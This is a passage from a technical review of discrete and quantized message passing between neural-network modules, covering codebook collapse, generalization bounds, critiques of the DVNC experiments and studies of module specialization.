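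In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed an adaptive method that lets the width of the channel vary with the input. The network has a pool of N quantizers, each with its own number of segments G_t, codebook of L_t vectors, and learned key k_t. A small network turns the message h into a query, and a softmax over the dot products of this query with the keys gives the probability of choosing each quantizer. Gumbel-softmax then selects one. In a second version, the quantizers form a chain, starting with the one that has the most segments. Each rounds the output of the one before it, and the network chooses which output to send.

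The network could always choose the largest codebook if nothing discouraged it, so the loss includes a penalty proportional to G_t ln L_t, where G_t is the number of segments and L_t is the number of codebook vectors. This quantity is the capacity in bits multiplied by ln 2. In experiments with cooperating agents, messages had one, two or four segments and codebooks had 16, 64 or 256 vectors. The possible capacities therefore ranged from 4 bits (one segment, 16 vectors), with a penalty of 2.8 before weighting, to 32 bits (four segments, 256 vectors), with a penalty of 22.2.

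Some pools also included a continuous option, with L_t set to one billion in the penalty. If that option counts as one segment, its penalty is 20.7, slightly less than the penalty for the 32-bit message, even though a continuous vector can carry far more information. In such a pool, the penalty would not reliably favour the narrower channel.

The method also loses part of the common vocabulary, because each quantizer has its own codebook and may use a different symbol for "red". A receiver that has learned one quantizer's symbol for "red" from simple scenes cannot automatically apply what it learned when a more complex scene triggers another quantizer. The choice among N quantizers can also carry up to log₂ N bits, which the penalty doesn't count.

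### When most of the codebook goes unused

A training step moves only the codebook vectors that some segment selected. In the example with four vectors, e₃ and e₄ stay where they are. If the messages keep moving away from them, segments may never select them again. This is *codebook collapse*, and it makes the real capacity smaller than the formula gives. If only ten of 30 symbols are in use, a message with 15 segments can carry 49.8 bits instead of 73.6.

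Researchers measure collapse in two ways. *Utilization* is the share of codebook vectors that at least one input selects. *Perplexity* also takes into account how evenly the network uses them:

$$C=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

where p_k is the share of segments that select vector k. If a network uses four vectors equally often, the perplexity is 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, utilization is still 100%, but perplexity is only 1.18.

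Larger codebooks do not help when collapse is severe. Fang, Guo and colleagues trained ordinary VQ-VAEs on ImageNet photographs with different codebook sizes. The network used 2.5% of the vectors in a codebook of 16,384 and 0.4% in a codebook of 100,000, which is roughly 400 vectors in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues attribute codebook collapse to training that updates each codebook vector separately. In a toy example with ten vectors and two target points, only the two nearest vectors moved. Their fix, SimVQ, freezes the codebook matrix C, trains a single matrix W, and uses the rows of CW as the symbols. Every change to W moves all these rows together. When the researchers also trained C, the collapse returned, because training could reduce the loss by changing only the selected rows of C.

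Lu and colleagues add that each training step also shifts the sender's outputs for all other inputs, but not the symbols for those inputs. If so, larger batches should help, since more symbols are updated before the sender changes, and reconstruction did improve with batch size. They propose two fixes. NS-VQ also moves unselected vectors towards the current output, with a weight that shrinks with distance. TransVQ passes the entire codebook through a small transformer and trains the transformer instead of the individual vectors.

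The table shows their results on photographs of faces, with 8,912 codebook vectors of 64 numbers each. The error measures how much the statistics of the reconstructed images differ from those of the originals.

| Method | Vectors in use | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC, with nearest-vector updates | 0%, rounded | 26.00 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 28% | 25.87 |
| VQGAN with moving averages | 100% | 19.39 |
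| SimVQ | 100% | 14.37 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 100% | 13.70 |

The last four methods all use the full codebook, but their errors range from 13.70 to 19.39. Fang, Mou and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Under mild conditions, a codebook with the smallest possible rounding error uses all its vectors, but a codebook that uses all its vectors can still place them badly.

A well-initialized codebook can still collapse. *NSVQ* (2026), a separate method from Lu and colleagues' NS-VQ, describes training a continuous autoencoder to convergence and then setting the codebook by k-means on its outputs. Codebook utilization still fell steadily once training with rounding began. This is a concern for DVNC, which also starts from k-means and then trains the senders and the codebook together.

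Other repairs place the codebook vectors near the messages. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) describes a simple version that resets vectors that were little used over the last ten batches to an average of recent outputs. This improved reconstruction, as did shortening the vectors from 64 numbers to 16 while enlarging the codebook to match.

In their work on distribution matching, Fang and colleagues instead add a penalty on the distance between the overall distributions of messages and codebook vectors. They approximate both as Gaussian. For single numbers with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

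$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

For vectors, the corresponding formula uses means and covariance matrices. The penalty updates only the codebook, so it pulls even unused vectors towards the messages without restricting what the sender can produce. On ImageNet, with a codebook of 16,384 vectors, it raised utilization from 2.5% to 100% and perplexity from 361 to 15,539.

A model can use every vector in its codebook and still lose information before rounding. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) examines WavTokenizer, which converts speech into symbols. WavTokenizer used all 4,096 of its codebook vectors, but its outputs before rounding varied along only about four of the 512 available dimensions. Enlarging the codebook cannot restore the information these outputs have already lost.

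These studies concern images and sound, usually with thousands of symbols, while codebooks for messages between modules tend to be much smaller. Lu and colleagues also tested codebooks with 64 vectors. All six methods used every vector when each had three numbers, but when each had 64 numbers, VQGAN-FC used only 66% of the vectors and VQ-VAE-2 used 82%. In Liu and colleagues' RIMs, a message with G segments uses codebook vectors of 300/G numbers, which is 20 for 15 segments and 300 for one. Collapse is therefore more likely to matter when a message has few, long segments.

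### The generalization bounds

Liu and colleagues support DVNC with two theorems about how far the loss on new data can differ from the loss on n training examples. Let φ(h) be the loss when the receiver gets message h. For one particular message Q_k out of the L^G possible ones, let φ_k equal φ when the rounded message is Q_k and 0 otherwise, and let α be the largest size of φ_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every k:

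$$\left|\mathbb E\big[\phi_k(q(h))\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_k(q(h_i))\right|\le\alpha\sqrt{\frac{G\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For continuous messages of m numbers and length at most R, the second theorem divides the space into small balls and lets φ_k be the loss within ball k. With D = m ln(4√(nm)), the bound becomes

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\bar\varsigma_k\,R/\sqrt n$$

The last term is a noise term, where ς̄_k is the share of training examples in the ball multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss can change there. Discrete messages have no such term because the receiver gets the same vector for every input with the same symbols.

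The table works out both bounds for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Message | G ln L, or m ln(4√(nm)) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 segments, 30 symbols | 51.0 | 0.052α |
| 15 segments, 60 symbols | 61.4 | 0.057α |
| 30 segments, 30 symbols | 102.0 | 0.073α |
| 64 continuous numbers | 516.5 | 0.161α + ς̄_k R/100 |
| 1 segment, 100 symbols | 4.6 | 0.020α |
| 2 segments, 10 symbols each | 4.6 | 0.020α |

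For the 74-bit message in the first row, the bound is about a third of the bound for 64 continuous numbers, even before adding the noise term. Liu and colleagues give the example of a continuous message with about 100,000 numbers, for which the bound is 7.7α. This bound rules nothing out, because no loss exceeds α in size.

These are upper bounds, so the network with the smaller bound doesn't necessarily have the smaller error. The continuous bound allows for messages anywhere in a 64-dimensional ball, while real messages may occupy only a small part of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that such structure would lower the bound. The two theorems also divide the space differently, one into codes and the other into balls, so they do not bound quite the same quantity. Both concern only the gap between training and test loss, and a network whose channel is too narrow can have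 a small gap but a large loss on both training and test data.

The first theorem covers little, because its proof only has to account for uncertainty about how often each message occurs. Once the message is Q_k, the receiver's input is fixed, and so is φ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, and the proof applies it to each of the L^G messages. This is why the bound contains G ln L, the logarithm of L^G.

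The result therefore applies to one message at a time. The total loss is a sum over all possible messages, and with L = 30 and G = 15 there are 1.4 × 10²² of these, so adding up their separate bounds does not give a useful bound on it. The first theorem also assumes that the codebook is fixed and the messages are independent samples, whereas training fits the senders and the codebook to the same examples.

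Two further theorems in the appendix address both gaps. They cover the total loss and allow the codebook and the senders to be learned, for tasks with two possible labels. But the number of messages now appears directly under the square root, not as a logarithm. Ignoring the other terms, the bound with discrete messages is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4L^{G}\ln 2}{n}}$$

where C is the largest possible loss. For L = 30, G = 15 and n = 10,000, this is about two billion times C. To bring it below C, the number of possible messages must be under about 3,600, or less than 12 bits. A code for 100 colour-shape pairs would pass this test, at 0.17C, but another term grows with the number of parameters in the sending network. In the simplified version that Liu and colleagues give, that term alone exceeds C at n = 10,000 once the network has more than 5,000 parameters. The corresponding bound for continuous messages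 is larger still, so the appendix compares two bounds that are both far too large to be informative for networks of realistic size.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues extended the first theorem to their adaptive method. Its bound averages the capacity terms of the quantizers according to how often the network uses each one, then adds a cost for having N ≥ 2 of them:

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

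With three quantizers and the same n and δ, this term is 0.032α. To match the bound for a fixed 74-bit message, the adaptive network would have to use only about 6 bits per message if all its messages had the same capacity. It could also achieve a better bound than the fixed network by reaching a lower training loss.

None of these theorems favours reusable symbols. The holistic and factored codes for ten colours and ten shapes, in the last two rows of the table, have the same bound because the bound depends only on capacity.

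The theorems also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, but a test of new combinations changes the distribution. Suppose red circles never occur in the training distribution and have a message of their own. That message then adds nothing to the average loss, either on the training data or in expectation over the training distribution, so the first bound holds even if the receiver gets every red circle wrong.

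## What experiments with discrete messages found

The theorems do not cover unseen combinations, so the evidence for discrete messages comes from experiments. In 2021, Liu and colleagues added DVNC to transformers, graph neural networks and RIMs without changing the rest of each network. For their tests on shifted data, they chose tasks in which the modules have to communicate, discrete terms can describe the messages, and the shift changes what the modules communicate. These criteria favour the method, so the results may not carry over to tasks without these features.

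### Transformers: questions about several objects

The transformers answered Sort-of-CLEVR questions about one, two or three of the objects in a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Messages | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.75 ± 0.83 | 76.00 ± 1.41 | 57.25 ± 1.30 |
| Discrete, 16 segments | 98.00 ± 0.89 | 84.00 ± 2.94 | 61.33 ± 2.62 |
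| Discrete, 8 segments | 98.75 ± 0.43 | 88.00 ± 0.82 | 62.67 ± 1.70 |
| Discrete, 1 segment | 98.50 ± 0.50 | 80.50 ± 7.53 | 58.50 ± 4.72 |

With eight segments, the error rate on two-object questions fell by half, from 24% to 12%. Accuracy on one-object questions was already close to 100% and hardly changed. The averages and spreads are consistent with only three to five runs per setting, but the gain on two-object questions is much larger than the spread between runs.

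With one segment, the gains were smaller than the spreads. A one-segment message is a single symbol, as in a holistic code, so this result fits the idea that useful messages have several parts. But if the codebook size stayed the same, the single symbol had only an eighth of the capacity of eight segments. Its codebook vectors also had eight times as many dimensions, which makes codebook collapse more likely. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result.

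As in the workspace experiments, training included every pairing of colour and shape. The 12-point gain therefore shows that rounding helped the transformer learn this task, but it does not show whether rounding helps with new combinations.

### Graph networks: fewer objects and different balls

In the grid-world tasks, objects of different shapes and colours stand on a 5×5 grid. Each action pushes an object in a random direction, and the object moves unless the edge of the grid or another object blocks it. The graph network predicts the next state, and a prediction counts as a hit if it is the nearest candidate to the network's encoding of the true next state.

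Liu and colleagues trained networks on five objects and tested them on three and on two, with flat shapes in one version and 3D shapes in another. DVNC raised the hit rate significantly in both versions, across a wide range of codebook sizes and numbers of segments. They also trained networks on three interacting balls of radius 3 and tested them on balls of radius 2, and DVNC again did better than the continuous network.

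The result with fewer objects is somewhat surprising, because rounding a sum of fewer edge vectors than in training could easily pick a wrong symbol. Rounding may have helped by mapping the changed sum to the same symbol as before. If two distant neighbours and four distant neighbours both produce the symbol for "nothing in the way", the receiver gets a message that occurred in training in either case. Averaging the edge vectors instead of adding them would also reduce the effect of the missing neighbours without a codebook, but Liu and colleagues did not report this comparison.

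"Discrete-Valued Neural Communication" used a third shifted setting for validation, with four objects in the grid worlds and a radius of 4 for the balls. If the codebook size and number of segments were chosen this way, DVNC had an advantage, because the continuous network has neither to adjust. This is a minor concern for the grid worlds, where DVNC showed gains across many settings.

### Eight Atari games and their p-values

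The same kind of graph network also predicted the next state in eight Atari games. Training began at frame 50 of each game, while testing began at frame 150 and used a different version of the game software.

| Game | Continuous | Discrete | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.00019 |
| Bank Heist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
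| Double Dunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.00041 |
| Space Invaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.0096 |

Models using discrete messages scored higher in all eight games. Liu and colleagues write that the improvement was significant in six games and marginally significant in the other two, but their table has only five significant results at the usual threshold of 0.05. Ms. Pac-Man and Berzerk are close to that threshold, while Boxing, with a p-value of 0.69, is not. Liu, Lamb and colleagues kept both the claim and the table when they published the paper at NeurIPS as *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*.

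Running eight tests also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. After the correction, the result for Double Dunk is no longer significant, which leaves four games.

The p-values are hard to reconstruct. In both Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, the gain is about 0.6 times the typical spread between runs. With equal numbers of runs, an ordinary t-test would give the two games similar p-values, but the published value for Bank Heist is more than a thousand times smaller. A paired test could produce such a difference, but the paper does not name the test.

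The gains also vary in practical size. In Pong the score doubled, but the network still missed about 70% of the time. In Bank Heist, the game with the smallest p-value, the score rose by only 0.024.

### Recurrent modules and the place of the rounding

Liu and colleagues tested DVNC in RIMs on an adding task in which dummy inputs follow the numbers. They trained with 500 dummy inputs and tested with 1,000, and DVNC reduced the error significantly. They describe the gain on handwritten digits at unfamiliar resolutions as moderate, and clearest at the resolutions furthest from those used in training.

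They then tested whether it matters which values the network rounds. In the adding task, rounding the inputs or the updates to each module's state worked better than no rounding, but much worse than rounding the messages. In the graph networks, rounding the combined message worked better than rounding each edge vector separately.

This is the paper's best evidence that a bottleneck is especially useful at the communication step, but it has two weaknesses. In an adding task, rounding the inputs may discard part of the numbers the network has to add, so input rounding was likely to do worse for reasons unrelated to communication. Rounding also helped to some extent everywhere it was tried in RIMs, so part of the benefit may come from a general effect, such as less overfitting or less accumulated error over a long gap.

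Liu and colleagues note that DVNC can help only if communication between specialized modules matters for the task, and that rounding reduces the range of functions a network can represent. They suggest using larger values of G and L to offset this reduction and watching the training loss to detect it.

### When the network chooses its own codebook

In their 2022 follow-up, Liu and colleagues used seven of the Atari games and a grid world to compare continuous messages, a fixed codebook and their adaptive method, which picks a codebook for each message. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness*, the extended version Liu, Lamb and colleagues published in 2023, adds a test on newly collected images with ten kinds of cropping that never occurred in training. Each cell below gives the score on familiar kinds of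 images, then the score on the cropped ones.

| Task | Continuous | Fixed codebook | Adaptive | Adaptive, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 / 0.090 | 0.152 / 0.102 | 0.170 / 0.117 | 0.177 / 0.117 |
| Bank Heist | 0.397 / 0.198 | 0.371 / 0.251 | 0.406 / 0.270 | 0.414 / 0.271 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 / 0.335 | 0.584 / 0.483 | 0.630 / 0.501 | 0.580 / 0.512 |
| Boxing | 0.873 / 0.678 | 0.908 / 0.701 | 0.929 / 0.710 | 0.957 / 0.761 |
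| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.152 / 0.099 | 0.135 / 0.110 | 0.054 / 0.050 | 0.057 / 0.051 |
| Pong | 0.169 / 0.109 | 0.201 / 0.120 | 0.205 / 0.135 | 0.225 / 0.145 |
| Grid world | 0.674 / 0.410 | 0.672 / 0.559 | 0.664 / 0.600 | 0.692 / 0.601 |
| Space Invaders | 0.138 / 0.102 | 0.199 / 0.109 | 0.258 / 0.168 | 0.232 / 0.182 |

On familiar images, the fixed codebook scored slightly below continuous messages in Bank Heist, Ms. Pac-Man and the grid world, though all three differences are within the spread between runs. On cropped images, it scored higher in all eight tasks. In the grid world, for example, rounding messages to the codebook raised the score on cropped images from 0.410 to 0.559. We would expect this if cropping slightly disturbs the messages and rounding removes the disturbance. These results are good evidence that discrete messages can make a network more robust, but cropping does not test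 generalization to new combinations of familiar parts.

The 2022 follow-up's scores for Bank Heist are less than half the 2021 scores, even on familiar images, so the two setups must differ considerably, and the follow-up is not a replication of the 2021 results. Bank Heist had the smallest p-value in 2021, but in 2022 the fixed codebook did slightly worse on that game with familiar images.

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the adaptive method beat the fixed codebook in seven of eight tasks, counting the better of its two versions in each task. Individually, each version beat the codebook in six tasks on familiar images and seven on cropped images.

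The exception is Ms. Pac-Man, where both adaptive versions scored about a third as much as the continuous version on familiar images and about half as much on cropped ones. Liu and colleagues do not explain these low scores, but they may be related to another finding, that across the eight tasks the adaptive network used narrower channels where its test scores were lower. They suggest that hard tasks need a tighter bottleneck, or that training on hard tasks sometimes produces a channel with too little capacity. They measured difficulty by the network's own score, so a game could also count as hard because the channel was too narrow.

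On the unnamed tasks where a continuous option in the pool helped, some messages apparently needed more detail than the available codebooks could carry.

The same method was also tested on separate agents in two cooperative games. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the other, a team had to avoid randomly moving ghosts. Each agent saw part of the scene and sent an encoding of it to the rest of the team, and the receiver combined these messages and rounded the result. Both adaptive versions beat the fixed codebook in the first game. In the second, the chained version beat it and the simpler one tied with it.

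However, the fixed codebook had only one segment and 16 symbols, or 4 bits per message, while the adaptive network could use up to 32 bits. A fixed 32-bit channel might have done just as well. The tests also used the same games and teams as training.

### What the tests left out

The 2021 paper has 14 tasks, counting each Atari game, and the follow-up has ten. None of them tests a combination of familiar values that was withheld from training. Such a test would be easy to set up in the grid world. Training could include scenes in which the red object blocks the green one and scenes in which the blue object blocks the yellow one, but none in which the red object blocks the yellow one. The test would then use only scenes in which red blocks yellow.

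*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) tests generalization to new combinations of forces. Its networks trained on five bodies moving under one force at a time: gravity, drag, a spring force or the Lorentz force, which acts on moving charges. They then predicted motion under two, three or four of these forces together, in some cases with fewer bodies. In a related test with images, the comparison networks matched the paper's networks in either performance on familiar data or sparsity of the bottleneck, so neither a better fit to the training data nor sparsity alone could explain a difference in generalization.

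The DVNC experiments also lack controls that would separate discreteness from other effects of rounding. Network size is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the codebook adds only 600 parameters (30 symbols of 20 numbers each). Three other explanations are harder to exclude.

**Capacity.** A fair comparison would give continuous messages the same capacity as discrete ones. Adding noise makes this possible. If a message has m numbers with signal variance S, and Gaussian noise adds variance N to each, its capacity in bits is at most

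$$C=\frac m2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac SN\right)$$

The RIMs had messages of 300 numbers. Matching the 74-bit example would require noise with about 2.5 times the variance of the signal (S/N ≈ 0.4). If a network with this much noise generalized as well as DVNC, low capacity would explain the gain. If it did worse, discreteness would have an advantage beyond limiting capacity.

Training with even a small amount of noise makes a receiver ignore small differences between messages, as rounding does. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, has a similar effect. The RIMs used a dropout rate of 0.5, so they already had some protection against overfitting. But Liu and colleagues did not compare rounding the messages with applying noise or dropout to them.

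The commitment loss, one of the extra loss terms, pulls messages into tight clusters. Training a network with this loss but sending its messages unrounded would show how much of the benefit comes from clustering and how much from rounding.

*Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares dense continuous, sparse continuous and discrete encodings of an agent's observations to separate the effects of sparsity from those of discreteness. However, it does not study messages between modules.

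### Continuous messages with noise

The closest published test of these alternatives is *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Dianbo Liu, first author of the DVNC papers. Each agent consists of a speaker that encodes an image and a listener that reconstructs it. The agents trained separately, each on its own class of image plus some images from every other class. The researchers varied the overlap between the agents' training data from 5% to 90%, then connected one agent's speaker to another's listener and measured the reconstruction error. Connecting agents this way resembles the "hot-swapping" of components that Liu and colleagues had hoped for in 2021.

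Discrete messages of 32 symbols gave an average error 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than continuous messages on three image datasets, and 7.1% lower on a set of retinal scans. Messages of one symbol did about as well as continuous ones. So far, the results support discrete messages with several symbols.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the plain autoencoder that had produced the continuous messages with a variational autoencoder. This network adds random noise to each message during training and penalizes message distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution. When agents had little training data in common, these noisy continuous messages now had the lowest error, followed by discrete messages and then plain continuous messages.

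The penalty limits how much information a message can carry and pulls every agent's messages towards the same distribution. Either effect could help agents understand each other, and neither requires symbols. In another setup, agents trained with messages that were half discrete and half continuous, and the discrete half did better once the agents shared more than 90% of their data. That advantage disappeared when agents used only one kind of message.

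This experiment tested image reconstruction by whole agents, so it does not show what happens between modules inside a network. But it weakens the argument that DVNC's gains must come from discreteness, because the 2021 experiments compared DVNC only with ordinary continuous messages.

### Later uses of quantized messages

No other group appears to have published a replication of the DVNC experiments. Most later work on quantized messages aims instead to save bandwidth between robots or other agents. In *ClusterComm* (2024), each agent groups its internal states by k-means and sends the number of the group. The goal is "little performance loss" compared with an unrestricted channel, so discreteness is treated as an acceptable drawback. *Residual Vector Quantization For Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Perception* (2025) compresses the feature maps that agents share about their surroundings.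 It rounds each vector with one codebook, then rounds the remainder with a second, and so on, with identical codebooks on every agent. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) is closer to the original motivation and treats a learned codebook as the common language of a team of agents.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, report better performance with less communication. Four agents search a 20×20 grid for targets, and each sees only the 5×5 area around it. A learned gate controls when an agent sends a message, and each message is one of 16 symbols.

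| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8 ± 2.1% | 0 |
| Continuous messages with an information penalty | 28.8 ± 3.1% | 2,616 |
| Full observations | 35.2 ± 3.4% | 2,800 |
| Learned gate and codebook | 38.8 ± 2.2% | 800 |

Farooq and Iqbal also ran one of the controls that the DVNC papers lack. They enlarged the network that shares full observations to the size of their own, and it reached 36.1 ± 3.2%. They report a p-value of 0.048 for the remaining gap, which is above the 0.01 threshold they set for their experiments. An ordinary t-test on the listed averages and spreads, with eight runs each, gives about 0.07. The evidence for a gain in success is much weaker than the evidence for a saving in bandwidth.

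The gain also seems to depend on how often the agents communicate. When Farooq and Iqbal removed both penalties on sending messages, their system used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time, the same as sharing full observations. Success rose slightly with codebook size, from 36.2% to 39.1%, so a smaller vocabulary did not help. They trained new agents for each team size, so it is unclear whether agents could use the same symbols in an unfamiliar team.

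Discrete networks have generalized perfectly when their designers supplied more of the solution. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) trained graph networks to carry out algorithms such as breadth-first search, which explores a network of points in order of distance. The networks had to move between a fixed set of discrete states, and during training they received the correct intermediate state at every step. They then solved larger problems than those in training with no loss of accuracy. Rounding suits this task because it keeps small errors from growing from step to step. But the supervision specified which states to use, whereas DVNC has to discover its symbols from the task alone.

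Some researchers working on agents built from language models are now moving in the opposite direction, from discrete messages to continuous ones. These agents already exchange discrete symbols because they communicate in text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) replaces the text with the sender's continuous internal states, which a small trained adapter converts for the receiver. *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives a common framework for such methods, which can send input embeddings, the states of a particular layer, or the stored keys and values of the attention mechanism.

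## Whether a narrow channel makes modules specialize

The second premise of the argument for bottlenecks is that a narrow channel forces each module to do its own part of the work and send only the result. Most of the experiments so far measured network performance, which can improve without any division of labour between modules. Testing the premise requires separate measures of how the modules connect, what each one does, and whether the network uses all of them.

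### Wiring, work and collapse

*Structural modularity* is the degree to which connections lie within groups of units instead of between them. A common measure, Q, is the share of connections within groups minus the share that random wiring would put there. Take two groups of equal size, with every possible connection inside each group and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. The share within groups is 1/(1 + p), and random wiring would give 1/2, so

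$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Q is 0 when every unit connects to every other, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections between the groups remain.

*Specialization*, also called functional modularity, is the degree to which a module does one sub-task and not the others. Suppose a network has R modules, and each input calls for one of R equally common rules. The mutual information I(m; r) measures, in bits, how much knowing the chosen module m reduces uncertainty about the rule r. The ratio I(m; r) / log₂ R is 1 when each module handles exactly one rule and 0 when the choice of module is independent of the rule.

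*Module collapse* is a training failure in which the network hardly uses some modules and gives others several jobs. In 2022, Mittal and colleagues measured it by looking at the least used module:

$$C=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where p(m) is the share of the work that goes to module m. The table applies both measures to four modules and four rules.

| Division of the work | Specialization | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
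| Each module handles one rule | 1 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth is idle | 0.75 | 1 |
| One module handles all four rules | 0 | 1 |

A network can therefore use its modules evenly without any specialization, or specialize fairly well while one module does nothing.

### Two digits and one bit

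Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how few connections it takes to make two modules specialize. Each module had 100 recurrent units and received a picture of its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The correct answer was the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. For example, the answer for 7 and 3 is 7, and the answer for 7 and 4 is 4. Each module produced its own output, and the network used the more confident output as its answer.

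The task has an obvious division of labour, in which each module recognizes its own digit and sends the other a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of cross-connections from one in each direction to all 10,000 and measured specialization in three ways:

- **Retraining:** They put a layer of five units between each module and its output. After training, they froze everything except the final weights and retrained those to name one of the two digits. A specialized module should succeed with its own digit and fail with the other. Without the narrow layer, retraining worked well even on modules with random recurrent weights, because 100 units retain so much of the picture.
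- **Weights:** They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best identified a given digit and counted how many lay in each module.
- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, changed the other, and measured how similar a module's states remained.

| Cross-connections in each direction | Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 (18%) | 0.35 | Little or none on any measure |
| About 1,100 (11%) | 0.40 | The weight measure begins to rise substantially |
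| 100 (1%) | 0.49 | The retraining and correlation measures begin to rise |

A network with Q = 0.35 is quite modular by the usual standard, but its modules did not specialize. On two of the three measures, modules specialized only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them remained.

Even 100 connections make a wide channel for this task, because each one transmits a number at every time step and the modules need to exchange only one bit. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because the modules need to communicate so little, and that a task requiring more communication might shift it, but they did not test one.

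These results support the premise for very narrow channels but raise doubt about wider ones. Naming a digit takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a 74-bit message, as in the codebook example, could name the digit and also convey a good deal about the picture. If capacity matters in the same way as the number of connections, a codebook of that size would do little to make modules specialize.

### Specialization changes over time

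*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) extended the experiment to modules of 25 units and replaced the weight measure with one based on silencing a module and recording how much worse the network becomes at naming each digit. Specialization was again weak in networks with Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. Accuracy fell as specialization rose, and was higher in networks with more cross-connections, which also add parameters.

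Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at every time step. When the pictures stayed the same and the channel was wide, specialization dropped when the modules first communicated and then stayed level. All the information was available from the start, so further messages added little. When they added fresh noise to the pictures at each step, specialization kept falling, because every step gave the modules something new to exchange.

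In another version, each digit appeared at a random time. A module began to specialize in its own digit when that digit appeared. If only the other module's digit was visible, the module began to specialize in that one instead. The shift was faster in networks with more cross-connections. Specialization here depends on the wiring and on what information has arrived and when. A single measurement at the end of a run can therefore miss a division of labour that existed a few steps earlier.

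### The right split of inputs

Each digit module received only one picture, which made it much easier for the modules to specialize. When Béna and Goodman gave both pictures to both modules, specialization was much lower. It then depended most on the size of the modules, rather than the number of cross-connections, and occurred only when a single module was too small to recognize both digits. Marincat's experiment also suggests that separate inputs help, since most of those networks failed on new chains of operations when every module received the whole chain.

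Specialization also increased when both modules fed a common output, and when a layer of five units separated the modules from the output. With separate outputs, one module often determined all the decisions and had to represent both digits, while the other supplied context. This is also a division of labour, but the measures count it as low specialization because they capture only which digit a module represents.

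Qian and colleagues compared a split of the inputs directly with a bottleneck. Their networks learned a bell-shaped function of two numbers:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\exp\!\big(-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)\big)$$

All the training points had two positive or two negative inputs, and all the test points had one of each, so this test does withhold pairings of familiar values. In training, for example, 0.5 appeared with positive inputs and −0.5 with negative inputs, but the two never appeared together.

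The researchers trained three kinds of network, with ordinary weight decay as the only penalty. In the modular network, each input went to its own block of units, and later layers combined the results. The bottleneck network had a similar shape, but its first layer received both inputs. The third network was fully connected.

The modular network's error was almost the same on the unseen pairings as on the training data, while the bottleneck and fully connected networks both did much worse on the unseen pairings. Each block in the modular network had learned to square its input, up to a scale factor and a constant, which is the reusable operation the task calls for. The same pattern appeared when Qian and colleagues built the target from random sine waves and withheld random patches of the input space.

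The bottleneck network failed because its narrow part could carry any mixture of the two inputs, and mixing them fit the training data as well as keeping them separate. In the colour-shape example, the equivalent would be a sender that blends colour and shape before transmitting them through a channel of the right width.

Even with the right split, the modular network failed in two or three of 20 runs because it found a different solution that fits the training data equally well. In a simple version of this solution, each block squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the sum. For (0.5, 0.5), the blocks give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which leads to the correct output of 0.37. For (0.5, −0.5), they give 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which leads to an output of 1 instead of 0.37. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when averaging these runs,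 so their average for the modular network does not reflect the failures.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how the correct split reduces the data a network needs. Suppose eight objects differ in three two-valued features, such as size, shape and colour, and each object also has a unique label. A linear module that receives only the features can learn its part from three examples, provided they are linearly independent. Three random objects meet this condition 57% of the time, and four random objects include three that meet it 91% of the time. A network must train on all eight objects to learn the complete mapping, including the labels. A module that receives both features and labels can lose this advantage by using the labels as a shortcut.

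### Sub-tasks that come apart

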